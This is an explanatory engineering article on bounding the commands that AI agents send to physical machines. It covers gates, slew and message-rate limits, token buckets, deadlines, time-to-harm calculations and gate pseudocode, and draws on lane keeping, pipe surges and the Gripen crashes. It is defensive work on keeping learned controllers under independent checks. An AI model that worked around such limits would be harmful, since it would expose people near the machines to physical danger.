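# Limiting how fast and how often an AI agent can command physical machines

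## What can be limited between an AI agent and a machine

AI agents send commands to air-handling plants, robot arms, drones and scientific instruments. An agent here is the learned software that issues the commands, whether a language model calling software tools or a neural network driving motors. The commands ultimately reach an actuator, a device that acts on the physical world, such as a motor, valve, brake or heater. Between the agent and the actuator, engineers can place limits that the agent cannot change. They can restrict which values the agent may set, how far a value may change in a given time, how many messages the agent may send, and how much network capacity and computing time it may use.

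### The path of one command

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) gave language models write access to a real air-handling plant that dries and conditions the air of a test chamber. One night a model raised the plant's humidity setpoint from 5% to 6%. A setpoint is a target value that a conventional controller works to reach.

The request went first to a gate, a simple, non-learned component that checks every command from the agent to the actuator. Joo and Kim's gate first checked whether the run allowed that setpoint, then whether the value was in its permitted range (3% to 7%), and then whether a person had recently written to the plant. Last, it checked the change against limits on step size, hourly change, cumulative change and the waiting time between changes. The gate then wrote the value, read it back and logged the command. From then on, the plant's programmable logic controller,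 an industrial computer, ran the equipment without the model.

On a small robot, the same path fits on two circuit boards. In the delivery robot described in *A Unified AI, Embedded, Simulation, and Mechanical Design Approach* (2025), a Raspberry Pi computer sends velocity commands over a serial link to a microcontroller. A motor-control task on the microcontroller reads the wheel speed and checks a failsafe timer, or watchdog, which triggers a safe reaction if valid commands stop arriving. A conventional controller then compares the commanded velocity with the measured one and sets the motor's drive signal.

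The conventional controller matters for the choice of limits, because it turns a sudden command into a sudden force. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robotics, write a common joint controller as

u = K(a − q) + B(ȧ − q̇) + f

where u is the torque, a the commanded joint angle, q the measured angle, K the stiffness and B the damping. The dots mark velocities, and f compensates for loads such as gravity. If the commanded angle jumps by half a radian and K is 100 newton-metres per radian, the first term alone adds 50 newton-metres at once. A gate that spreads the jump over a second spreads the torque too. A current cap in the motor drive holds the torque down whatever the gate let through.

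| Point on the path | What an engineer can limit there |
|---|---|
| The agent's tools or output format | Which variables it may command, and by what kinds of action |
| Gate | Range, size of each change, change per unit of time, cumulative change, number of messages |
| Network | Bits per second, packets per interval, priority over other traffic |
| Conventional controller | How fast the setpoint ramps, the controller's output range, how sharply it responds |
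| Motor drive or valve positioner | Current, torque, speed, travel |
| Processor that runs the agent | Share of computing time, time allowed per result |

In *OperAItor* (2026), a language-model agent for running chemical plants may change the targets of eight control loops and the feed rate. It may not write physical plant inputs, retune the controllers, alter protection thresholds or bypass the separate safety system. The interface rejects unknown actions, out-of-range setpoints and malformed requests, and returns them for correction.

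### Agents on three time scales

Language models that manage plants send commands minutes apart. Joo and Kim prompted theirs every ten minutes to manage a chamber whose temperature has a time constant of about three hours (the time a simple system takes to complete about 63% of its eventual change). In *ThermoLLM* (2026), tested in simulation, a model plans heating and cooling setpoints for five zones over 75 minutes, applies only the first 15 minutes of the plan, and plans again. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and ventilation control, describes the general pattern, in which the agent sends setpoints at intervals many times longer than those at which a conventional inner controller samples its sensors. That controller may act hundreds of times between two messages from the agent.

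Robot policies built on large models typically issue action chunks, which are short sequences of future motor commands generated in one inference (one run of the model). They do this because they run too slowly to compute each command separately. According to *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026), a robot running at 50 commands per second needs one every 20 milliseconds, but the policy π0 takes 76 milliseconds to generate a chunk. Gao and colleagues report that π0 predicts 50 actions at a time and, at that command rate, replans after executing 25 of them, or every half second.

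When a model sends actions in chunks, the number of messages a gate receives depends on where the gate is. In the usual set-up, which *FASTER* (2026) describes, a policy server runs the model and a separate robot client controls the motors. With π0, a gate on the link between them receives about two messages per second, while a gate next to the motors receives fifty. The gate on the link has to unpack each chunk and check every action in it. It also has to check the join with the previous chunk, because Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) found in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* that pauses and jerky movements arise at those boundaries.

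Small neural networks can run inside the fast control loop. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, trained networks to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a four-rotor drone, at 50 and 100 commands per second. The drone network sets the thrust of each rotor directly, whereas most earlier neural controllers for such drones passed thrust and rotation-rate setpoints to a conventional controller, according to *RAPTOR* (2025). Without that conventional controller, a gate has to check commands within each 10- or 20-millisecond cycle.

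### Message rate and slew limit

The message rate is the number of commands sent per unit of time, regardless of their content. A slew limit caps how much a commanded value may change per unit of time, regardless of how many messages are sent. Neither limit implies the other. The supply-air temperature setpoint in Joo and Kim's plant was allowed to range from 15 °C to 21 °C, so without a slew limit a single message could have moved it by 6 °C. Conversely, a thousand messages that all request 18 °C change the setpoint at most once.

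Repeating a command leaves the target unchanged only if the command gives an absolute position. Many robots take increments instead. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper at 0.10 metres, for which "go to 0.12" and "move by +0.02" request the same thing. Sending the absolute command a thousand times leaves the target at 0.12 metres, but sending the increment a thousand times moves the target 20 metres if each increment is counted from the last commanded position. A duplicated or retransmitted increment therefore causes extra movement.

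A cap on the size of each change limits the slew rate only if the message rate is also capped, because the maximum slew rate is the step cap multiplied by the message rate. *Adaptive Control of Scientific Instruments with Nonstationary Responses through Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes agents that tune ion sources, which produce beams of charged particles. The acceleration voltage may lie anywhere between 5 and 45 kilovolts but may change by at most 5 kilovolts per shot. Crossing the whole range therefore takes at least eight shots, and how long that takes depends on how often the source fires. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) describes a robot arm that receives one bounded increment every 50 milliseconds, so at most 20 per second. Sending the same increments every 25 milliseconds would double the commanded speed.

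A slew limit caps speed when applied to position commands and acceleration when applied to speed commands. A velocity command also stays in force, so one message can keep a vehicle moving indefinitely. This is why the delivery robot's motor task checks a failsafe timer.

Joo and Kim's results suggest which limits stop the most commands from a slow agent. Their gate refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it in 14 runs. Fifteen named a setpoint outside the run's permission, nine exceeded the cap on cumulative change, and one exceeded the permitted step. None failed on the waiting time between changes, so a cap on message rate alone would probably have stopped very few of them.

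### Counting messages with a token bucket

A limit of "two messages per minute" leaves open whether an agent that stayed silent for an hour may then send 120 at once. Network engineers settle this with a token bucket, which holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens per unit of time. Each message uses one token, and the gate refuses or delays any message that arrives when the bucket is empty. At most b + r·t messages can then pass in any interval of length t. *Sub-additive service curves in the Network Calculus analysis* (2026) describes b as the burst, the most that can arrive simultaneously, and r as the long-run maximum rate.

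A token bucket with rate r = 2 commands per minute and burst b = 3 passes at most 3 + 2 × 10 = 23 commands in any ten minutes, 5 in any one minute, and 3 at the same instant. A cap of 23 in any ten minutes would be much weaker on its own, since it would let all 23 through in the first second. *On Traffic Characterization in Time-Sensitive Networking and Deterministic Networking* (Jiang, 2026) gives the exact conversion, in which a cap of N packets in any interval T guarantees a token bucket with burst N and rate N/T, so the burst here would be 23.

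It also matters where the gate counts commands, because a queue or network between the gate and the machine can bunch messages together if it delays them by varying amounts. Jiang shows that if the delay never exceeds Δ, the outgoing messages still fit a bucket with the same rate r, but with a burst of b + r·Δ. A delay of up to one minute raises the burst from 3 to 5, so the machine may receive 25 commands in ten minutes even though the gate released no more than 23 in any ten minutes.

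### Link, loop and processor

"Bandwidth" has three meanings in this field, and a specification that does not say which one it intends is close to useless.

Link bandwidth is the number of bits per second that a network connection carries or reserves for one sender. A bandwidth cap limits how many messages an agent can send per second, depending on their size. An agent that sends 100-byte commands a hundred times per second needs 80 kilobits per second. A cap of 8 kilobits per second would reduce that to ten commands per second, but any of them could still request a full-range jump.

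Loop bandwidth is the range of frequencies over which a controlled machine can follow its commands, and it is a property of the machine and its controller. For a simple system with a three-hour time constant, like Joo and Kim's chamber, the response starts to fade when commands cycle faster than about once every 19 hours. A supply-air setpoint that swings up and down every ten minutes would hardly show in the chamber temperature. Engineers can deliberately lower the loop bandwidth by retuning the controller or filtering the setpoint.

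Processor share is the fraction of computing time reserved for one program. Cao and colleagues' largest network used about 2.6% of each 10-millisecond control period on a 128-megahertz microcontroller, but that small share did not limit what the network could command. Capping an agent's share protects the other programs on the same chip, which may include the gate.

### Deadlines and the two meanings of "non-deterministic"

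A deadline is the latest time at which a result is still useful to the machine. Physics sets the deadline. Gao and colleagues point out that a mobile robot has to stop within the free space ahead, however much of the available time its sensors, computers and brakes use. Jitter is variation in the timing of something that should happen regularly. A program's worst-case execution time is an upper bound on how long it can take to run on given hardware.

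With those bounds, engineers can use deterministic scheduling, which shares a processor or network by fixed rules, to calculate in advance the latest time each task will finish. The delivery robot approximates this with a real-time operating system that gives its motor-control task priority over message reception and safety checks. But engineers can't calculate finish times from priorities alone, because they also need a worst-case execution time for each task.

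Cao and colleagues came close to supplying a worst-case execution time for learned software. Their networks took between 10 and 259 microseconds, with a standard deviation below 25 nanoseconds over 1,000 timed runs on one type of chip. The timing varied so little because the networks have a fixed size and no branches that depend on the data. These measurements are good evidence of steady timing, but a worst-case execution time also has to hold for runs that nobody timed.

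People often object that AI agents are "non-deterministic", which can refer to their output or their timing. *Modeling Time in Computing*, a 2008 survey, uses the first sense, calling a system deterministic when its current state and input determine its next state. arc42, a software-architecture documentation project, distinguishes functional determinism (the same inputs and state produce the same outputs) from temporal determinism (the system responds within stated time bounds). Ordinary software often lacks temporal determinism. According to a research question published on Cambridge Core, no widely used programming language specifies timing, which depends on the hardware and whatever other software shares it.

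In practice, a model can have one of these two properties without the other. Policies like π0 start each chunk from random noise, so the same camera image can yield different motions. But they refine that noise in a set number of steps, so *Same Path, Less Time* models their inference time as a fixed part plus a fixed time per step. A model that stops computing early on easy inputs can give the same answer every time for a given input but take longer on some inputs than others. Lee (2021) adds in *Determinism* that determinism is a property of models of systems and depends on how one defines their inputs and behaviour, so calling something deterministic means little without specifying what must repeat.

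A gate can check a command without assuming the agent is repeatable, so variation in the agent's outputs is tolerable. Variation in its timing requires a deadline and something that acts when the agent misses it, such as a watchdog or a simple, verified backup controller that takes over.

### The claim behind every limit

A limit bounds how much can change before a person, an alarm or a backup controller can react, but it does not make a command right. With a step cap s and a token bucket that allows bursts of b commands and refills at rate r, the commanded value can move by at most s × (b + r·T) during a reaction time T.

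Suppose a gate capped each change of the supply-air setpoint in Joo and Kim's plant at 0.5 °C and used the bucket above. If an alarm took effect within one minute, the setpoint could change by at most 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 °C before then. If nothing intervened, twelve commands could move the setpoint across its whole 6 °C range, and the bucket would release them in four and a half minutes. In that time the chamber would warm by less than 0.03 °C, if it behaves as a simple system with a three-hour lag. Anyone watching only the chamber temperature would notice nothing wrong, which is a reason to cap cumulative change as well, as Joo and Kim did at 3 °C. Whether 2.5 °C is tolerable depends on the time to harm, the shortest time in which the permitted commands could bring the machine into a dangerous state.

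The claim has a gap, since danger can also grow while the command stays the same. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), whose author heads a company working on such checks, describes a warehouse robot driving at 1.2 metres per second. With a quarter-second delay and braking at 1.6 metres per second squared, it needs 0.75 metres to stop, not counting a safety margin of 0.2 metres. An obstacle stands 0.8 metres ahead, hidden from the sensors, and the agent repeats its last velocity command. The commanded change is zero and the message rate is normal, but about 40 milliseconds later the robot can no longer stop in time.

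## How to choose the limits

In Or's example, a warehouse robot reaches an unavoidable collision without changing its command. Engineers therefore have to derive a safe limit from the harm they want to prevent and the way the machine moves, not from the commands alone.

The procedure is to name the harm, compute the time to harm on the assumption that the agent sends the most damaging commands the gate would pass, and tighten the limits until

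time to harm > detection time + reaction time + margin

Detection time runs from the first bad command until a person, an alarm or a watchdog registers it. Reaction time runs from then until the correction takes effect on the machine. If the backup controller's commands pass through the same slew limit as the agent's, the resulting delay counts as reaction time. Tightening the limit then increases both sides of the inequality, and past some point it stops helping.

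The calculation also depends on the starting state, so a fixed limit has to satisfy the inequality from the worst state in which the agent may operate, such as the highest speed, the heaviest load or the smallest distance to an obstacle. The margin covers whatever the model of the machine leaves out.

### Naming the harm

Car engineers have a routine for the first step. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018), Becker and colleagues at a US government research centre applied it to a generic lane-centring system. They listed hazards for the whole vehicle and rated each by its severity, how often the car would be exposed to it, and whether the driver could still control the outcome. They derived five safety goals from the hazards, then 47 functional safety requirements from the goals.

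One of their hazards is that the system steers too little and the car leaves its lane. In a companion study, *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Steer-by-Wire Steering System* (2018), Becker and other colleagues list unintended sideways motion as a hazard. A tight slew limit on steering reduces unintended motion but makes insufficient steering more likely, so an engineer who lists only one of these hazards will always have a reason to move the limit in the same direction.

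To compute a time, the engineer also has to turn the hazard into a measurable threshold. "The car leaves its lane" might become "the car moves one metre sideways". A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on either side, so moving one metre sideways puts the wheels on that side over the line.

### A car that drifts sideways

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), usually cited as ISO 11270, covers lane-keeping assistance on highways, where the driver remains responsible. It limits the lateral acceleration that the system causes to 3 metres per second squared (m/s²), and lateral jerk, the rate at which that acceleration changes, to 5 m/s³. The jerk limit applies to a moving average over half a second, and this averaging greatly affects the time to harm.

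Suppose a car is travelling straight along its lane when the agent starts to steer towards the edge as hard as the limits allow. If the jerk limit of 5 m/s³ held at every instant, sideways acceleration would climb steadily and reach its limit of 3 m/s² after 0.6 seconds. By then the car would have moved 5 × 0.6³ / 6 = 0.18 metres sideways and would be drifting at 0.9 m/s. It would cover the remaining 0.82 metres of a one-metre drift in another 0.50 seconds, for a total of about 1.10 seconds.

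The averaged limit is looser. Average jerk over half a second is the change in acceleration during that time divided by 0.5, so the limit amounts to

a(t) − a(t − 0.5) ≤ 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 m/s²

where a(t) is the lateral acceleration at time t. Nothing in this restricts how the change happens within the half second. The worst permitted command is an immediate jump to 2.5 m/s², followed by a step to 3 m/s² half a second later. When that step comes, the car has moved 0.31 metres and is drifting at 1.25 m/s. It covers the rest in 0.38 seconds, for a total of about 0.88 seconds.

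| Limit on the steering | Worst permitted command | Time to drift 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s², with jerk capped at every instant | Acceleration climbs to 3 m/s² over 0.6 s | 1.10 s |
| 3 m/s², with jerk averaged over half a second | Jumps to 2.5 m/s², then to 3 m/s² after 0.5 s | 0.88 s |
| 3 m/s², with no limit on jerk | Jumps to 3 m/s² | 0.82 s |

The averaged jerk limit therefore adds only 0.06 seconds to the effect of the acceleration limit alone. It is also optional, because ISO says jerk "should" be limited, and its standards use "should" for recommendations. A real car would be somewhat slower in every row, since steering motors and tyres can't change acceleration instantly.

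UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, appears to use the same half-second moving average, capping lateral jerk at 5 m/s³. That limit comes from a clause in Law Insider, a database of legal wording, which doesn't name the regulation, but the wording fits Regulation 79. The regulation's 3 m/s² limit on lateral acceleration is better documented, since GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020) records a proposal to relax it.

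The company comma.ai, which develops the driver-assistance software openpilot, has published its own conversion of these limits. Its *Safety* page cites ISO 11270 and ISO 15622 and gives 0.9 seconds as the time for maximum actuation to move the car one metre sideways, which agrees with the averaged calculation. An engineer who read the jerk limit as a cap at every instant would overestimate the driver's available time by about 0.2 seconds.

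Whether 0.9 seconds is enough depends on who has to react. comma.ai's design requirement is that the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely, and openpilot monitors the driver for distraction. Suppose a driver takes 0.4 seconds to notice the pull and 0.6 seconds to turn the wheel, and the engineer adds a margin of 0.2 seconds. None of the limits in the table gives the required 1.2 seconds. To get it from an acceleration cap alone, the cap has to be

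2 × 1 m / (1.2 s)² ≈ 1.39 m/s²

which is less than half the ISO value. Time to harm grows only with the inverse square root of the acceleration cap, so halving the cap lengthens it by about 41%. Halving a jerk cap does less still. While jerk is the only active limit, distance grows with the cube of time, and the gain is about 26%.

The starting state matters as much as the choice of averaging. If the car is already drifting towards the edge at 0.5 m/s, the averaged limits leave 0.71 seconds instead of 0.88. The car also keeps drifting after the driver reacts. In the 0.88-second case, it passes the one-metre mark at 2.4 m/s sideways and, slowing at 3 m/s², would need almost another metre to stop drifting. The threshold therefore has to be a state from which the backup controller, or here the driver, can still recover.

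Time to harm is easily confused with time to line crossing, which ISO defines in its simplest form as the distance to the lane boundary divided by the speed of approach. Time to line crossing can serve as an alarm but can't be used to set a limit, because it assumes the present drift will continue. It is infinite for a car running parallel to the line, even though the agent could steer the car over the line within a second.

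### Closing a valve on a long pipe

Suppose an agent sets the position of a valve at the end of a 1,200-metre pipe, fed by a reservoir, in which water flows at 2 m/s. If the valve shuts suddenly, the moving water has to stop and the pressure behind the valve rises by

Δp = ρ × a × Δv

where ρ is the density of the water, Δv is the loss of flow speed, and a is now the speed at which pressure waves travel along the pipe, here 1,200 m/s. The surge is 1000 × 1200 × 2 = 2.4 million pascals (2.4 MPa), or about 24 times atmospheric pressure.

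Suppose the pipe can withstand 1 MPa above its working pressure. If the valve can close in half a second and the flow falls steadily as it closes, the surge passes 1 MPa after about 0.2 seconds. No operator can react in that time, and an alarm would help only if it triggered something very fast. The steering limits gave the driver more time to react, but here the engineer needs a limit that keeps the surge below 1 MPa.

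Slow closure achieves this because the pressure wave travels up the pipe, reflects from the reservoir and comes back as a wave that lowers the pressure. The round trip takes 2L/a, where L is the length of the pipe, so here it takes 2 seconds. A valve that closes faster than this produces the full surge. If the closing time T is longer, relief from the early part of the closure arrives while the valve is still moving, and the peak is approximately

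Δp ≈ ρ × a × Δv × (2L/a) / T = 2ρLΔv / T

The approximation assumes that the flow falls at a constant rate and that friction is negligible. Closing the valve over 10 seconds, or five round trips, reduces the surge to a fifth of 2.4 MPa, which is 0.48 MPa. The shortest closing time that keeps the surge within 1 MPa is 4.8 seconds. An engineer who chose 10 seconds to leave a margin would set the slew limit at 10% of the valve's travel per second.

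That figure is safe only if the flow falls in proportion to the valve's travel, and in many valves it doesn't. If most of the flow stops during the last fifth of the travel, a 10-second closure stops it in about 2 seconds, and the surge is close to the full 2.4 MPa. The slew limit has to be set for the steepest part of the valve's flow curve, or the gate has to convert positions into flow before it applies the limit.

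A slew limit also doesn't prevent the agent from reinforcing the waves. In the same frictionless pipe, suppose the agent reduces the flow at the permitted rate for 2 seconds, restores it over the next 2, and then reduces it again. Each reversal coincides with a returning wave and adds to it. The pressure at the valve rises to 0.48 MPa above normal, falls to 0.96 MPa below it, and reaches 1.44 MPa above it after 6 seconds. The agent stays within the slew limit throughout and never changes the valve's flow by more than a fifth. Friction would damp the build-up in a real pipe, but an engineer who relies on the slew limit should also restrict how soon the agent may reverse direction. Waiting times, like hourly and cumulative limits, matter most for agents that manage slow plants.

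### When a limit is too tight

The same limits also restrict the commands that keep a machine safe. At 30 m/s, the top of the speed range for which ISO 11270 requires lane keeping to work, a car limited to 1.39 m/s² of lateral acceleration can't follow a bend with a radius below about 650 metres (speed squared divided by acceleration). At 3 m/s² it can follow one of 300 metres. The tighter limit gives the driver time to react to a bad command before the car leaves its lane, but it would also make the car leave its lane on many bends.

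A November 2020 proposal recorded by GlobalAutoRegs would have let automated steering exceed the 3 m/s² limit by up to 40% for up to two seconds, to deal with unexpected changes in the radius of a bend. At the raised limit of 4.2 m/s², a car could follow a 214-metre bend at 30 m/s, while the time to drift one metre would have fallen only from 0.88 to 0.85 seconds. The Dutch expert opposed the change, and GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal as withdrawn.

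If no limit leaves both enough time to react and enough steering authority, the engineer has to change something else. Driving more slowly is often the easiest option. At 20 m/s, a car limited to 1.39 m/s² of lateral acceleration can follow bends with a radius down to about 290 metres, and slowing down lets it follow tighter ones. Faster detection also helps, because every tenth of a second saved allows a looser limit.

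Slew limits do a less obvious kind of damage when a command has to move back and forth, as it does whenever an agent keeps correcting a machine's balance or heading. A sine-shaped command with amplitude A and frequency ω, in radians per second, changes at a rate of up to A × ω. A slew limit R passes it unchanged only while

ω ≤ R / A

A limit of 20 degrees per second starts to restrict a steering command that swings 10 degrees to either side when the command's frequency exceeds 2 radians per second, or about one full cycle every three seconds.

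Above the threshold, the output falls behind the command. When the command reverses, the output keeps moving in the old direction until the returning command meets it. At twice the threshold frequency, the output is a triangle wave that reaches only 79% of the intended amplitude and lags by 38 degrees of a 360-degree cycle. At three times the threshold, it reaches 52% and lags by 58 degrees. From about 1.9 times the threshold upwards, the lag is arccos(πR / 2Aω).

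Too much extra lag makes a feedback loop unstable, because its corrections arrive late enough to add to the error they were meant to remove. The phase margin is the amount of extra lag a loop can have before this happens. *Phase compensation of rate limiters in unstable aircraft* (Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson, 1996) gives a typical phase margin of 45 degrees for the JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter. By the formula above, a limiter adds that much lag when a command demands 2.2 times the permitted rate. This is a rough guide, since the formula treats the distorted wave as a delayed sine, but it suggests that a limiter can make a loop unstable without being badly undersized.

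The lag depends on the size of the command. In the steering example, a swing of 2 degrees passes unchanged at frequencies up to 10 radians per second. Tests that use only small commands will therefore miss the lag that large commands cause.

### The Gripen accidents

Saab lost two Gripens this way in the aircraft's early years. The Gripen is aerodynamically unstable, so a computer constantly moves the control surfaces to keep it steady and adds the pilot's commands to its own corrections. The surfaces can only move so fast, and this physical slew limit applies to the sum of the pilot's commands and the computer's.

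On 8 August 1993 an experienced test pilot was displaying a Gripen over central Stockholm. Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the official Swedish investigation, reconstructs the flight from its recorders. The pilot was in a slow left turn at about 300 km/h and an altitude of 270 metres when he briefly moved the stick fully to the right to level the wings. The aircraft rolled faster than it had in practice and went about 20 degrees past level. He corrected to the left and pushed the nose down, and the control surfaces began to move at their maximum rate.

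From then on, the delay between the pilot's stick movements and the aircraft's response grew. Each correction took effect late, so he made another, and the aircraft began to swing in both roll and pitch. When he pulled back hard to level off, the computer's delayed correction pushed in the same direction. The nose rose sharply, the computer needed to move the control surfaces faster than they could go, and the aircraft stalled. It was uncontrollable about 2.5 seconds after the pilot had started to leave the turn. He ejected unhurt at 6.2 seconds. The aircraft fell on the island of Långholmen, where about fifteen people reported injuries, most of them minor.

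The cockpit had a warning for this condition, but it lit up a second after the pilot began the hard pull, when he no longer had enough control to save the aircraft. Engineers had delayed all warnings by about a second to suppress false alarms from certain sensors, without analysing how the delay would affect each warning. That delay alone took up 40% of the time to harm, which was roughly 2.5 seconds.

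Statens haverikommission also found that Saab had known a pilot could stall the aircraft this way, but had judged the margin sufficient because it expected no pilot to steer like that. The investigators called the judgement reasonable, but thought the evidence about rate limits should have led to a deeper analysis. For setting limits, the mistake was to base the calculations on the commands Saab expected instead of the worst ones the system permitted. This mistake is at least as tempting with a learned agent, because its behaviour in testing may look consistent for months.

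In Saab's simulations, engineers increased the turbulence until pilots drove the control surfaces to their maximum rate during landings. Once the surfaces spent more than about 2% of the task at that rate, pilots had to compensate very heavily just to keep control. Pilots moved the stick less in the simulator than in flight, so the simulations probably understated how often the surfaces would reach their limit. The 2% figure applies to one aircraft and one task, but anyone who installs a slew limit can log the same quantity, the fraction of time the limiter is active.

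Another Gripen had crashed in February 1989. Statens haverikommission attributes both crashes to deficiencies in the control system. FlightGlobal attributes both to oscillations of this kind, which aviation engineers call pilot-induced oscillations.

The slew limit that contributed to these accidents was physical, and it restricted the stabilising computer as well as the pilot. A limit on the pilot's commands alone would have left the computer some of the surfaces' speed, so the accidents are not a reason to avoid slew limits. An agent that shares an actuator with a conventional stabiliser should likewise have its own limit. If a motor can turn at 50 degrees per second and the stabiliser may need 30 of those, the gate should limit the agent's commands to 20 before the stabiliser adds its own.

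### Reducing the harm a slew limit does

Saab used a similar approach. According to FlightGlobal, its revised software added 11 filters that reduced the pilot's commands as the control surfaces approached their maximum rate. The filters also removed the delay in response when the pilot suddenly reversed direction.

A software limit alone does not remove that delay. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson explain that software limiters on the servo commands keep the hydraulics from saturating, but that a saturated software limiter also adds lag and raises the risk of oscillation. Their solution is phase compensation. The patent *Method and apparatus for phase compensation in a vehicle control system* describes a circuit that measures how far the limited output has fallen behind, filters that error, and subtracts the result from the incoming command. This keeps the limiter's target close to its output,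 so the output can reverse almost as soon as the command does.

For example, suppose a command rises at 60 degrees per second for a quarter of a second and then falls just as fast, while the slew limit is 20 degrees per second. When the command reverses, it is at 15 degrees and the output is at 5. With an ordinary limiter, the output keeps rising for another eighth of a second, to 7.5 degrees, until it meets the falling command. With a perfectly compensated limiter, the output would reverse when the command does, at 5 degrees.

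With phase compensation, the output can settle away from the commanded value until the filter's correction fades. *Phase Compensated Rate Limiters for Alleviation of Pilot-Induced Oscillations* (2005) reports simulations in which phase-compensated limiters recovered much of the lost phase with little temporary bias. The time-to-harm calculation stays valid because an ordinary limiter can still be the last stage, so the machine never receives a change faster than R. Phase compensation makes the gate harder to verify, and a plant that reacts over hours doesn't need it.

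A related problem arises if the controller or agent in front of the limiter gets no signal that the limiter is active. A conventional controller that sums its error over time keeps adding to the sum while the limiter holds the machine back, and then overshoots. Anti-windup designs correct for the difference between what the controller commanded and what the actuator could deliver. *Anti-Windup Flight Control Design for Agile Aerospace Vehicles* (Pszczolkowski, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) refines these designs for vehicles whose actuators saturate in rate. A learned agent trained without the limiter has a similar problem. It probably helps to train the agent with the limiter in place and to report back the value that the limiter let through.

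Engineers can also set different limits for increases and decreases in a value such as speed. Or's warehouse robot needs 0.75 metres to stop when it brakes at 1.6 m/s². If a gate capped every change of speed at 0.5 m/s² to prevent sudden acceleration, the robot would need 1.74 metres. A cap of 0.5 m/s² for speeding up and 1.6 m/s² for slowing down prevents the same sudden acceleration and keeps the stopping distance at 0.75 metres.

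This works only if the engineer knows which direction is safe. Slowing down is usually safe, but a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, so ISO limits the deceleration that a lane-keeping action may cause to 3 m/s². If the deceleration exceeds 1 m/s², the action must not reduce the car's speed by more than 5 m/s. Closing the valve on the long pipe causes the surge, but opening it might flood whatever lies downstream. Withdrawing a command abruptly can also be dangerous, so ISO requires the steering action to fade out smoothly when the system goes to stand-by.

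### How few bits a controller needs

Limits on message rate and link bandwidth can also be too tight, and for unstable machines there is an exact result on how tight. In the early 2000s, Tatikonda and Mitter, and separately Nair and Evans, proved versions of what engineers now call the data-rate theorem. It concerns machines that drift away from their target when left alone, as a balanced pole does. In the simplest case the error grows in proportion to e^(p·t), where e is about 2.718 and p is the unstable pole, a number that expresses how fast the machine diverges. No controller can stabilise the machine over a link that carries fewer than

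p₁/ln 2 + p₂/ln 2 + … bits per second

with one term for each unstable pole (for a pole that is a complex number, its real part). Above that rate, a suitable way of encoding the information exists in principle.

With a pole at 3 radians per second, uncertainty about the machine's state grows by a factor of e³, or about 20, every second. Each bit received can at best halve that uncertainty, so keeping up takes at least log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits per second.

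Practical links carry far more than the minimum of 4.3 bits per second. Even a cap of 8 kilobits per second allows about 1,800 times as much. The theorem also doesn't limit how long the bits can take to arrive. One 100-byte message every three minutes averages more than 4.3 bits per second, but the machine would fall over long before the next message came.

Delay is therefore usually the tighter constraint. With an unstable pole at 3 radians per second, the error doubles every 0.23 seconds. It grows by about 26% during the 76 milliseconds that π0 takes to generate a chunk, and more than fourfold during the half second between chunks. If the machine has only this unstable pole and the controller corrects in proportion to the error, no controller setting can stabilise it once the total delay reaches 1/p, here a third of a second. A message-rate cap adds to that delay because a new measurement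 or correction may have to wait for the next permitted message.

An engineer who caps the messages of an agent that balances something should therefore work out the longest permitted gap between commands, add the delays of the sensors, network and model, and compare the total with 1/p. The total must be well below 1/p, because a loop close to the boundary oscillates at the slightest disturbance. If Joo and Kim's test chamber behaves as a simple system, it has no unstable pole, and the theorem's minimum for it is zero bits per second. The engineer can then make the message cap as tight as the time to harm requires without risk of destabilising the chamber.

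## Checking each command before it reaches the actuator

Once an engineer has chosen the limits, the gate has to apply them to every command. It should be short enough for one person to read in full, and it should run on hardware that the agent can't reprogram. For a single number, such as a steering angle, the core of it looks like this:

```
on start:
    last = measured position of the actuator

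on each message from the agent:
    now = time on the gate's own clock
    if the message is malformed or out of sequence,
       or its value is not a finite number:
        reject it and stop here
    x = clamp(value, lowest, highest)                # range
    x = clamp(x, last - step, last + step)           # change per message
    recent = all values in force from now - W to now
    x = clamp(x, max(recent) - D, min(recent) + D)   # change per window
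    send x to the actuator
    last = x
    restart the watchdog

when the watchdog runs out:
    start the safe reaction
```

Here clamp(x, a, b) returns x if it lies between a and b, and otherwise the nearer of the two.

The check for finite numbers has to come before any clamping. A neural network whose arithmetic overflows can output NaN ("not a number"), and every comparison with NaN is false, so a clamp may handle it unexpectedly. Vehicle code from Coventry University limits a requested motor speed by taking the smaller of the request and 4,000, then the larger of that result and zero. With the arguments in the code's current order, these C++ functions normally turn a NaN request into zero. If a programmer swapped the two arguments of the minimum function, which looks harmless, the same request would become 4,000.

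The variable "last" has to hold the last value the gate sent, not the last value the agent requested. If a gate that rejects large steps stored every request, then with the actuator at 0 degrees it would reject a first request for 40 degrees but allow a second, because the second would match the stored value.

The order of the clamps also matters. If a disturbance has pushed the actuator outside its permitted range, the range check moves the target to the nearest edge, and the later checks make the actuator return there gradually. If the range check came last, the gate would command a jump back to the edge.

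### Why a limit per message also needs a clock

A cap on the change per message doesn't reliably limit the slew rate if messages arrive faster than expected. In a version of openpilot's Toyota control code from around 2024, the steering angle could move away from centre by at most 0.15 degrees per message at speeds of 25 m/s and above. According to the code's comments, this allows 7.5 degrees per second and causes a lateral jerk of about 2 m/s³ at 75 miles per hour. Those figures imply 50 messages per second. If a fault made the software send 200 messages per second, the same cap would allow 30 degrees per second and about 8 m/s³, well above the 5 m/s³ in ISO 11270. Toyota's steering controller has internal limits that would probably hold the car below that, but not every actuator has such limits.

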